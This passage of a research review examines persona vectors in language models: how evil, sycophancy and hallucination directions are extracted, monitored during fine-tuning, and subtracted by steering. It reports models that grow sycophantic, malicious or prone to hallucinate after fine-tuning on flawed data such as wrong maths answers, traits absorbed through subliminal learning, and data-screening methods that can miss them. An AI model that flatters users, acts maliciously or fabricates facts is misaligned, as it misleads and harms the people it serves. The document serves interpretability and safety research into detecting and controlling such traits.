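Sentences from both poles worked better than positive sentences alone in all 15 combinations of model and concept when each set was measured from its own average, but in only 4 when the sets were measured from a shared centre. If that centre is midway between the positive and negative averages, the positive sentences share an offset towards the positive side, equal to half the distance between the averages. Positive sentences alone are therefore enough to find the line between the poles, but only if the negative sentences have already been used to choose the centre.

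Another experiment in the follow-up is more relevant to persona vectors, most of which contrast a trait with its absence. For each concept, the researchers compare two vectors. One runs from the opposite pole to the positive pole, for example from "This film is awful" to "This film is wonderful". The other runs to the same positive pole from neutral text, such as "This film lasts two hours". They move new activations the same distance along each vector and measure how much this changes the score of a classifier that tells the two poles apart.

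The vector from the opposite pole changed the score by 0.294 on average, and the vector from neutral text changed it by 0.055, less than a fifth as much. The comparison favours the first vector because the classifier learned from the same opposition that defines it. Sentiment and politics are also not character traits, so the result may not carry over to sycophancy. If it does, subtracting a sycophancy vector built against ordinary answers would mostly move the model in directions that have little to do with the difference between flattery and contradiction.

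### Traits that oppose each other only in behaviour

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, look for opposites in a different kind of vector. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and gave every copy the same 50 neutral prompts. Each copy's vector is its average activation at layer 31 minus that of the original model.

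All 276 pairs of these movements had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, whereas opposite traits should produce movements in opposite directions. The main reason is that fine-tuning moves a model partly in the same direction whatever the trait, and this shared drift made up about 52% of the length of each movement.

Removing the component that vectors share can create opposition between them. In the invented example of evil, kind and ordinary answers, the evil vector measured from the ordinary answers is (4, 3) and the kind vector is (4, −2), with a cosine of +0.45. Subtracting their average, (4, 0.5), leaves (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5), which are exact opposites. Any two different vectors become exact opposites in this way. With 24 vectors the effect is weaker, but the remainders still add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines.

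Hunter and colleagues therefore compared the supposed opposites with random pairs. Once they removed the drift, the supposed opposites were no more opposed than the random pairs (p = 0.68, where values below 0.05 usually count as evidence of a difference). The results were similar at layers 18 and 27. In the models' behaviour, traits rose and fell together in six groups. Only one of these groups, empathy, reappeared as an axis in the activations more clearly than chance would produce.

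This counts against inferring geometry from behaviour, since one trait can rise as another falls during training even if their directions inside the model are not opposite. It is weaker evidence about the poles of a single trait, because the supposed opposites came from a statistical analysis of behaviour and include pairs that are not antonyms, such as self-preservation and effort, or caring about humans and acquiring resources. Neutral prompts also give a model few occasions to be spiteful or caring, so the recorded movements may contain a lot of drift and little of the trait.

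The obvious ways to compare the vectors for two poles each bias the cosine between them. Computing each vector by contrasting one pole with the other forces the cosine to be near −1. Contrasting each pole with ordinary answers instead raises the cosine, because both vectors then include whatever separates role-play from ordinary conversation. Removing this shared part using only those two vectors forces the cosine back to −1.

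A fair test of sycophancy would extract flattery and needless contradiction separately, against the same ordinary answers. It would also extract a few dozen unrelated characters the same way, estimate the part the vectors share from those characters alone, and compare the two poles with random pairs. Each extraction would need repeating on fresh questions, because sampling noise pulls cosines towards 0. If two extractions of the same pole have a cosine of only 0.8, two perfectly opposite poles would have a cosine of about −0.8. Psychologists similarly disputed whether good and bad moods are opposites, and Green, Goldman and Salovey argued in 1993 that measurement error was hiding the opposition. None of the studies described here runs this test on evil, sycophancy or hallucination.

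### Sycophancy as a mixture

Sycophancy may not be a single trait at all. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that it is a blend of traits from HEXACO, a personality model with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They list five possible recipes, each a sum of narrower traits within those dimensions. Three of them are:

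| Recipe | Kind of sycophancy | Predicted effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness | Giving way to keep the peace | More polite disagreement |
| Gentleness + dependence − diligence | Agreeing instead of checking | More critical, detailed answers |
| Social self-esteem + patience − modesty | Flattering to gain standing | More direct, even blunt, disagreement |

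If this is right, sycophancy has several opposites. Reversing the first recipe gives a stubborn, detached and curious character, while reversing the third gives a modest, impatient one with a low opinion of itself. A vector extracted from a mixture of flattering answers would average over the recipes, and subtracting it would push the model towards a mixture of their opposites, of which needless contradiction might be only a small part.

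There is little evidence for the recipes. Jain and colleagues built 200 contrasting pairs each for sycophancy and the six dimensions, and compared the resulting vectors in four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion, followed by honesty-humility, and had little or no similarity to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This does not fit the recipes especially well, since all five include a form of agreeableness and only two include a form of extraversion.

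The link between sycophancy and honesty-humility is even stranger. The questionnaire defines low scorers on honesty-humility as people who flatter others to get what they want, so one would expect sycophancy to point away from it. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, which is part of honesty-humility, makes a model more sycophantic. The vectors may instead have picked up a humble, friendly writing style that both sets of examples shared. Jain and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to use more varied examples. They have not yet tested whether adding a recipe to a model causes it to flatter people.

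### The missing zero

Even if a trait has two poles and researchers have found the line between them, they still need to know where the ordinary model lies. In the invented example, the line from kind answers at (6, −1) to evil ones at (6, 4) does not pass through the ordinary answers at (2, 1). Measured along the line, ordinary answers are 40% of the way from kind to evil, but they are also 4 units off to one side. Subtracting any multiple of the kind-to-evil vector from an ordinary activation moves it parallel to the line, so it never reaches the kind answers.

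The residual stream provides no neutral point either. The projection formula measures from the point where every number in the activation is 0. That point has a technical role, because the model's normalisation step rescales activations relative to it. But ordinary text does not produce such an activation, and nothing in training makes a projection of 0 mean "neither evil nor good". Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that even the average of their neutral sentences need not be zero. Their method makes the choice of origin explicit by subtracting a reference point c from every activation. Applied to a projection, this gives

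p_c(h) = ((h − c) · v) / ‖v‖ = p(h) − p(c)

where p is the ordinary projection. Changing c shifts every projection by the same amount, so the differences between answers stay the same, but their signs may not. In the earlier worked example, with v = (4, 3), ordinary answers project to 2.2, evil ones to 7.2 and a new answer to 3. The sign of the new answer's projection depends on the reference point:

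| Reference point | New answer's projection |
|---|---|
| All zeros | +3.0 |
| Average ordinary answer | +0.8 |
| Midpoint between ordinary and evil | −1.7 |
| Average evil answer | −4.2 |

*Neural Transparency* treats a negative projection as negative expression of a trait, which is justified only if someone has shown that the reference point is neutral. The average ordinary answer is a sensible candidate for that point, but it is not fixed, because a model's ordinary answers about medicine may project differently from those about football.

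Adding a vector avoids the problem, because h + αv moves every activation by the same amount wherever zero is. Other interventions need an origin. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, for instance, also amplify activations by moving them further from a midpoint, in whichever direction they already lie:

h → h + tC(h − c)

Here C is the conceptor, c is the midpoint and t sets the strength. With C and c fitted to two opposite poles, the intervention made positive examples more positive and negative examples more negative, on average, in all 30 conditions. With C and c fitted to the positive pole and neutral text, it did both in only 7 of 30. To strengthen both ends of a scale, an intervention seems to need examples from both ends, but persona vectors are usually built from examples of one end and the ordinary middle.

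### When removing a trait adds it

The choice of origin also matters for ablation, which sets a projection to 0. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies it during training. Hunter and colleagues cite it as a way to remove unintended generalisation, meaning changes in behaviour outside the situations that the training data cover. Developers first find a direction for the concept that they do not want the model to learn. During fine-tuning they remove that direction from the activations at one or more layers:

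h → h − (h · u)u, where u = v/‖v‖

When training ends, they stop removing it.

CAFT is designed to keep training from using the direction u. It sets the projection onto u to 0 before the later layers receive it, so changing what the earlier layers write along u cannot make the training answers more probable. The training signal along u therefore vanishes at that point, and the model has to fit the data in some other way.

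Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, which looks like the opposite of removing it. Yet researchers present both methods as protection. If adding the evil direction helps by reducing how much training pushes the model toward evil, one would expect removing it to increase that push.

One possible explanation is that a projection of zero doesn't mean the trait is absent. Suppose that a model's ordinary activations project to −4 on the evil vector, and that fitting a set of bad training answers requires a projection of +1. Without any intervention, training has to raise the projection by 5 units. Preventative steering with 4 units of the vector brings it to 0 and leaves 1 unit to learn. CAFT also brings it to 0 by removing the direction, which makes this model 4 units more evil than usual.

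CAFT sets the model's projection to 0, so its effect depends on the model's ordinary projection. If that were +3, CAFT would subtract 3 units, pushing the model in the opposite direction from preventative steering. If it were 0, CAFT would not change the projection on average.

CAFT may therefore protect a model in one of two ways. It may act as unintended preventative steering, because the all-zeros point happens to lie further toward evil than ordinary activations do. Or it may work as intended, by blocking the direction, in which case it doesn't matter whether ordinary activations have a positive or negative projection. The two mechanisms treat individual activations differently. Steering by adding 4 units moves activations at −6, −4 and −2 to −2, 0 and 2, which keeps the differences between them. Ablation moves all three to 0, so the later layers no longer receive those differences.

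Experimenters could separate the explanations by setting the projection to values other than 0. For a model whose ordinary projection is −4, the predictions are:

| Intervention during training | Average push | Direction blocked? | If the push protects | If blocking protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the projection to 0 (CAFT) | +4 | Yes | Protected | Protected |
| Set it to −4 | 0 | Yes | Not protected | Protected |
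| Set it to −8 | −4 | Yes | Worse than no intervention | Protected |
| Add 4 to every projection | +4 | No | Protected | Not protected |

Setting the projection to −4 is the most useful comparison because it blocks the direction without moving the average activation. If it protects the model as well as CAFT does, shifting the average is unnecessary. If it fails while adding 4 units works, CAFT succeeds because of where the all-zeros point lies, and its success is not evidence of what a model without evil would be like. Both mechanisms may contribute, in which case every row except perhaps the third would show some protection.

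The experiment would need to include at least one trait with a positive ordinary projection, for which the push explanation predicts that CAFT makes the outcome worse. It would also need to test whether the model still learns the training task, since an intervention that stopped all learning would also look protective.

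## What persona vectors show during fine-tuning

To monitor a trait, researchers project a model's activations onto a persona vector, repeat the measurement with another prompt or a later version of the model, and check whether the projection and the behaviour change together. Because this method compares projections with each other, it works even without an agreed zero point.

### Reading a trait before the answer begins

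In the simplest monitoring experiment, Anthropic's researchers changed only the prompt. They combined various user questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and compared the projection before each answer with how strongly the answer showed the trait. High projections preceded evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers, so a monitor could in principle flag such an answer before the user sees any of it.

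Part of this success is unsurprising, because a vector extracted from prompts that demand or suppress evil should distinguish between such prompts. Predicting which questions will get worse answers under a single system prompt is harder, and a strong correlation across all the prompts does not guarantee that the vector can do it. A company that monitors its own chatbot mostly faces this harder problem, because its system prompt rarely changes.

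*Neural Transparency* describes a similar test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 25 system prompts per trait, five for each of five requested levels. The requested level accounted for 73–90% of the variation in projections for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The test did not compare the projections with the model's answers. The researchers also chose the layer with the best average fit on these prompts, so the reported fit is somewhat better than it would be on new prompts.

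Graded prompts reveal little about the far end of a trait such as evil, because an unmodified model's score is already at its floor.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that are hard to predict from the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write code with security holes could also behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the term strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the harmful content must also lie outside that domain, and the change must not be merely a loss of ability. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice because fine-tuning eroded its medical knowledge would not qualify.

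The persona-vector researchers built data sets to produce such changes, including one of wrong answers to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from a set of this kind. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 rather than 72. According to Anthropic, a model fine-tuned on mistaken maths answers showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination when it answered other questions.

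*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that this happens because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as if it were being steered with v. A small shift towards a careless or malicious character might make thousands of wrong answers more probable at once, and could be easier to learn than a separate mistake for each problem.

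The hypothesis requires the direction to exist before fine-tuning, and there is evidence that it does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors extracted early in a model's original training still steer the finished model. Later training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, and most of the suppression occurred when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Separately fine-tuned models also seem to change in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention step, by their importance to misalignment. Three of the top five appeared in every fine-tuned model the researchers examined.

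The size of the effect varies widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned, and larger models were more susceptible. Kowal and colleagues' insecure-code data raised the evil score of Qwen2.5-7B to only about 1 out of 100 and did not affect Llama-3.1-8B. Data that openly show a trait have a much larger effect, raising trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100% in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026).

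### Shifts along the vector

To measure what training has done, researchers can give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning:

shift = average projection after training − average projection before

Chen and colleagues found that these shifts correlated strongly with changes in behaviour, both when the training data openly showed the trait and when the change was unintended. A negative shift is evidence that the trait decreased, but not that the model gained an opposite trait.

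The correlation is weaker evidence that each vector measures its own trait if one broad change drives several traits. Evil, sycophancy and hallucination all rose after training on wrong maths, so a vector for any one of them might have tracked the other two. We can conclude that the sycophancy vector measures sycophancy in particular only if it predicts sycophancy better than the evil vector does.

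The shared drift that Hunter and colleagues found in activations also appears in behaviour. They fine-tuned three other models towards each of 24 traits, and separately on answers chosen to show no particular trait. One, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user whichever trait they trained. Across traits, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo some of a model's earlier training in good behaviour.

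A shift in projection can also reflect both a change in what the model writes and a change in how it processes text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two by having the original model read each fine-tuned version's replies, so that any difference in projection comes from the text. By this measure, training by imitation caused large shifts, while two other training methods kept the replies within about 0.3 of the reference on all seven traits tested.

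### Comparing the training answers with the model's own

A shift is known only once training has begun. Projection difference is an attempt to predict it from the data. For a prompt x with training answer y, researchers let the untrained model write its own answer y′ and compute

projection difference = (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

where a(x, y) is the model's average activation over the answer. Suppose v is the invented evil vector (4, 3), with length 5, and the data contain three prompts:

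| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a massacre | (6, 2), projection 6.0 | (5, 3), projection 5.8 | +0.2 |
| Solve a maths problem | (3, 1), projection 3.0 | (1, 0), projection 0.8 | +2.2 |
| Console a friend | (1, 0), projection 0.8 | (2, 1), projection 2.2 | −1.4 |

The training answer about the massacre has the highest projection, but the model would have written something similar, so training on it should change the model little. The wrong maths answer looks harmless but differs most from what the model would have written. The consoling answer has a negative difference because it is further from evil than the model's own answer.

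Kowal and colleagues derive this formula by simplifying influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The full calculation includes how a weight change made for one prompt affects the model's activations on others. Projection difference omits that part and treats the training signal at the chosen layer as proportional to the gap between the two answers. These simplifications make it faster. In their test, it took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for a method that keeps the omitted part.

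The shortcut doesn't account for how learning spreads between subjects, so it should work worst when the training data are far from the behaviour of interest. To test this, Kowal and colleagues mixed good and bad answers equally, ranked the examples by their predicted contribution to a trait, and trained new models with the top or bottom of the ranking removed. Projection difference did well with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. With wrong maths it was less reliable than the slower methods, and projecting the training answers without subtracting the projection of the model's own answers sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

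### The test on real conversations

The evidence most relevant to a vector's sign comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. For each trait, Anthropic's researchers picked samples with high, random and low projection differences and fine-tuned a model on each group. High-difference samples produced more of the trait than random ones did. Low-difference samples "typically show the reverse effect", meaning they produced less of the trait than random ones.

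The pattern remained after another model removed samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples would be hard for a person to spot. For instance, requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and samples that answered vague questions instead of asking for clarification promoted hallucination.

This is evidence that the ordering holds at both ends of the data. If the vector detected only flagrant flattery and gave everything else a meaningless score, the lowest-scoring samples would produce no less sycophancy than a random selection of samples without flagrant flattery. But the random group also contains some high-difference samples and the low group contains none, so the low group could produce less sycophancy even if none of its samples pushed the model away from sycophancy. Samples with a difference near 0 would make a better comparison.

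The baseline matters too. Suppose that an untrained model has a sycophancy score of 10 and that training on random samples raises it to 30. A model trained on low-difference samples could then end up in any of these positions:

| Score after low-difference training | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 20 | It became more sycophantic, but less so than with random samples |
| 5 | It lost some of its original sycophancy |
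| 0 | It lost all of it, and might or might not contradict users needlessly |

All three results would count as the reverse effect in a comparison with random samples. A score of 5 is consistent with both the two-ended scale and the one-sided dial, and a score of 0 could distinguish them only if needless contradiction were rated separately.

Kowal and colleagues' work on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, is a real case like the first row. The base model had an evil score of about 0.5 before fine-tuning and about 2.3 after fine-tuning on all the data. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of samples with the lowest projections on the evil vector gave a score of 0.8, which is well below the full-data result but not below the starting score. However, the starting score was already so low that it had little room to fall.

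Hunter and colleagues provide clearer evidence that training can reduce a trait. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned all three models on answers that showed little of the trait, and the trait fell below its level before fine-tuning in all 21 runs. They did not use persona vectors to choose these answers, so the result shows that the behaviour can move both ways, but not that the vectors are signed axes.

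### How far later work can predict the changes

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular pattern in how traits spread. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and counted how often the same behaviour appeared on others, such as home repairs. They describe the relation as

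Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 54% of the time. If the medical rate fell to 50%, the repair rate would fall to about 31%.

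For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate. They typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers, and some models deviated a lot. In OLMo-3-7B, unsafe behaviour learned from extreme-sports advice spread to medicine with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

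These predictions use rates of behaviour rather than projections, so they don't directly test persona vectors. They also require measuring the model on the training subject after fine-tuning, whereas projection difference needs only the original model and the data. In the formula, −2 means that about 2% of answers are unsafe, so the negative numbers don't represent an opposite trait.

Predicting how training for one trait affects a different one is harder. Hunter and colleagues compared several forecasts using rank correlation, which is 1 when a forecast puts every change in the right order and about 0 when it is no better than chance:

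| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average change from training other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given descriptions of the tests | about 0.35 |
| Known correlations between human traits | 0.32 |

A forecast that ignored which trait the researchers were training was as accurate as one based on asking the model to show that trait. Training for cooperation improved cooperation in all three models, but it also unexpectedly made them more willing to help with harmful requests and more inclined to recommend harsh punishment, which monitoring cooperation alone would have missed.

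### What a correlation can miss

Persona-vector screening rests on the assumption that a harmful sample differs from the model's own answer along the chosen vector. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, casts doubt on that assumption. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to favour an animal and had them write lists of numbers. "Student" models trained on those lists came to favour the same animal.

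Weckbecker and colleagues used methods that estimate each sample's effect on the weights to try to find the responsible samples. The best method ranked the data well for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B but much worse for elephants, and in another model it barely worked on whole samples except for dogs. They did not test persona vectors, but point out that projecting samples onto a vector takes less computation and does not model how each sample changes the weights. The influence seemed to come from a small fraction of the tokens, so scoring whole samples may have diluted it. Projection difference also averages over whole answers, so it could have the same weakness.

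*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. It recommends checking models at intermediate points in training, because measuring only at the end would miss the chance to stop early.

Even a reliable correlation doesn't show whether changing the projection would change the behaviour, or which layer to change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they fine-tuned only the last three layers than when they fine-tuned only the first three. But steering Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and how far the behaviour spread did not vary consistently with depth. The layer where steering has the most effect is therefore a poor predictor of where training will make a trait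 spread.

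## What happens when a trait is subtracted from a running model

If a model has acquired a bad trait, subtracting the trait's vector should bring the model back towards its ordinary behaviour, whether the trait works like a two-ended scale or a one-sided dial. The two accounts predict different results for a model that behaves normally to begin with, but much of the evidence on evil, sycophancy and hallucination comes from models that researchers first fine-tuned or instructed to misbehave.

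### Removing an acquired trait

Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, then subtracted the matching persona vector while the models wrote. The unwanted traits weakened, but the models also became "less intelligent", and their scores could fall on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Some loss is unsurprising because the subtraction shifts the model's activations in the same way at every token, including those in a chemistry answer where the trait plays no part.

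Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, put numbers on this for the two models of the original work. They instructed each model to show a trait, subtracted the vector and measured the trait score. They also measured accuracy on MMLU and on the GSM8K maths problems, compared here with the unsteered model:

| Model and trait | Trait score before | Trait score after | MMLU | GSM8K |
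|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | −0.4 | −3.0 |

Subtraction did little harm, but Llama kept more than half of each trait. This may be partly due to the choice of strength. Perin and colleagues looked for the coefficient that brought out a trait most strongly when added, as long as the answers stayed coherent, and then reversed its sign.

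Subtracting all three vectors from Llama at once lowered the trait scores further, to 17.1 for evil, 28.3 for sycophancy and 56.2 for hallucination, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.1% to 55.0%. The MMLU score barely changed (68.3 to 67.0), so damage that appears when a model has to write out several steps can fail to show up on a multiple-choice exam.

Steering can also lower a trait score by damaging the model's output. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added vectors for 50 behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, trait scores typically rose and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. They used only positive coefficients, but a low score after a strong subtraction could also reflect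 incoherence.

### Evil

Unmodified Llama and Qwen both scored 0.00 for evil in Perin and colleagues' tests, so the trait score cannot register anything that subtraction does to them. Their most useful result here comes from a different measure and a different kind of intervention. They turn the persona vector into a permanent change in the model's weights, which adds

α(w · x)s

to the output of a module that receives the input x. Here s is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and w is a list of numbers computed from the module's own weights and its average input. For the average input, w · x is positive, so a positive α adds the trait and a negative α subtracts it. For other inputs the push may be larger, smaller or even reversed, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally.

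On Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, Llama scored 50.1 without the evil edit, 45.7 with evil added and 55.5 with evil subtracted. The two changes are nearly symmetrical, and subtraction raised the score above the unedited model's, as a signed axis would predict. The result also fits the dial, because a model that gets only half of the test right may still have some bad judgement to lose. A higher score also means better moral choices, not the moralising or self-sacrificing kindness that might lie at the opposite end from evil.

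Another of their results suggests that removing evil often just restores the ordinary assistant. When they instructed Qwen to be evil, subtracting the hallucination edit lowered its evil score from 69.9 to 0.02, and subtracting the evil edit lowered it to 0.17. In Llama, subtracting the hallucination edit lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2. Both vectors may include some willingness to play the part that the system prompt assigns, so that subtracting either one makes the model drop the part. This seems likelier than malice depending on a tendency to make up facts. The overlap is lopsided, however, since subtracting the evil edit from Llama barely reduced hallucination (97.5 to 93.8).

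### Sycophancy on questions of opinion

Sycophancy is easier to test, because researchers can measure it on a scale that continues below zero. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Their measure is

sycophancy logit = log P(answer that agrees with the user) − log P(answer that disagrees)

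A positive value means the model prefers to agree, 0 means it is indifferent, and a negative value means it prefers to disagree.

They subtracted a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 two-option questions by contrastive activation addition (CAA), an earlier method that resembles persona vectors. They did not test the original persona vector for sycophancy. They also tried ready-made vectors for roles that involve doubt or scrutiny (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge), each of which runs from the default assistant to the model playing that role. The approximate average logits were:

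| Intervention | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Random vectors, same size as the subtraction | 0.79 | 1.90 |
| Doubting role added (average of three) | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | 0.13 | 1.03 |

The doubting-role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, although they weren't designed to target it. Part of the effect in Qwen was not specific to any of these directions, since random vectors produced more than half of the reduction from subtracting the sycophancy vector.

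On average, neither model disagreed with the user more often than it agreed. Subtraction lowered Gemma's agreement rate from about 60% to 51%, and a model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50%. The researchers tried several strengths and chose the one whose effect differed most from that of random vectors. So the trait nearly disappeared in Gemma and no opposite replaced it, as the dial predicts. But a rate of 50% doesn't prove independent judgement. Each question appeared in both answer orders, so a model that always chose option A would also score 50%, and Gemma has a strong bias towards option A.

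If doubt and agreeableness were two ends of one scale, adding agreeable roles should have raised sycophancy by about as much as doubting roles lowered it. In Gemma, the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator vectors raised the logit by 0.03 on average, while the doubting roles lowered it by 0.60. The test wasn't fair in Qwen, because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time and the pacifist vector made it repeat "the truth that is the truth".

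This asymmetry counts against a simple scale of roles, but the agreeable vectors are not the doubting vectors with their signs reversed. In Gemma, the judge vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the peacekeeper vector, higher than its cosine with either of the other doubting roles. The contrarian role, which sounds closest to needless contradiction, was even less predictable. Adding its vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but subtracting it reduced sycophancy in Qwen. The scientist role showed the same reversal.

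### Does less flattery mean more contradiction?

Kelkar and colleagues also used eight true claims and eight false ones to check whether their vectors made Qwen contradict facts. Qwen answered all 16 correctly with the sycophancy vector subtracted, with the skeptic or judge vector added, and without steering. With the devil's advocate vector added, it gave 13 correct answers and three unclear ones.

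An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that the doubting roles, unlike the CAA vector, kept the model accurate when the user was right. That would have been evidence that subtraction makes the model contradict users needlessly. Regrading the answers removed the difference, because the original keyword count had marked a reply as hedging even though it plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

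Eight true claims are too few to rule out the effect. A model that wrongly contradicted users on 30% of true claims would still make no mistakes on eight of them about 6% of the time. The grader, OpenAI's Astra model, also had information on which vector had produced each answer, and about two-thirds of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters.

Personal advice is a harder test because a good adviser must decide when to disagree. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* uses situations that people described on Reddit. A judge model first classifies, from the description alone, whether a good reply should challenge the person. It then checks whether the reply does so without contempt. Unsteered Olmo-3-7B-Instruct pushed back in 16% of the cases that warranted it and 1% of those that did not.

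Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised warranted pushback to 18%, and doubling the strength raised it to 20%. The researchers then built another vector from replies that pushed back constructively, contrasted with replies that did not push back at all. Adding that vector at three strengths had a much larger effect:

| Strength of the pushback vector | Warranted pushback | Unwarranted pushback |
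|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 3% |
| 2 | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 39% | 5% |

The comparison gives the pushback vector an advantage, because its examples came from models trained to give better advice and some of the test situations were also used to build it. The strengths of the two vectors are also not comparable. The researchers call these results exploratory.

Even so, separate evidence suggests that the sycophancy vector doesn't capture constructive pushback. Projections onto it barely distinguished replies that pushed back from replies that didn't, scoring 0.57 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Projections onto the impoliteness vector identified contemptuous replies with a score of 0.98. So persona vectors can track some qualities of advice very well, but flattering less seems to be largely different from challenging constructively.

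The study rates advice on how comforting or challenging it is, and separately on whether it respects the person's judgement and faces the facts. So someone who comforts well can become less agreeable by turning either honest or cynical, and a push towards disagreement does not determine which.

Steering can produce needless contradiction if the vector points toward challenging replies. In one of the retrained models, adding a vector that runs from supportive replies to challenging ones raised unwarranted pushback from about 6% to 21%. The examples used to build that vector include both kinds of reply, whereas the usual contrast set for sycophancy contains no needless contradiction.

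### Hallucination

Subtraction could lower the hallucination score by producing justified doubt, needless professions of ignorance or plain nonsense.

Subtracting hallucination with Perin and colleagues' edit raised Llama's rate of choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 39.2%. Adding hallucination lowered it to 35.0%. This hints that subtraction makes the model more truthful. But the test is multiple choice and requires an answer, so a model that had started declining too many questions could score just as well.

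Contrastive weight steering, which finds a trait's direction in the weights through fine-tuning, gave a more worrying result. It cut Llama's hallucination score from 97.5 to 3.3, one of the best trait scores in the study. MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. These figures would result if the model answered "I don't know" to every maths problem, or if it still recognised correct answers but could no longer write out a solution.

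Qwen's results with Steer2Edit, which edits the parts of a model that align with a steering vector, look more like general damage. With hallucination subtracted, GSM8K fell to 0.8% and MMLU to 24.1%, which is about chance for four options. Both methods change the weights, so neither result shows what happens during generation, where subtracting a single trait lowered GSM8K by at most 4.2 points. The results do show why it matters, when a hallucination score falls, to check whether the model still answers questions it could answer before.

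### Traits whose two ends have names

Steering works in both directions more often for the standard dimensions of personality psychology. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find the activation direction that best predicted the scores on each dimension. The characters ranged from very introverted to very extraverted, so the data covered both ends.

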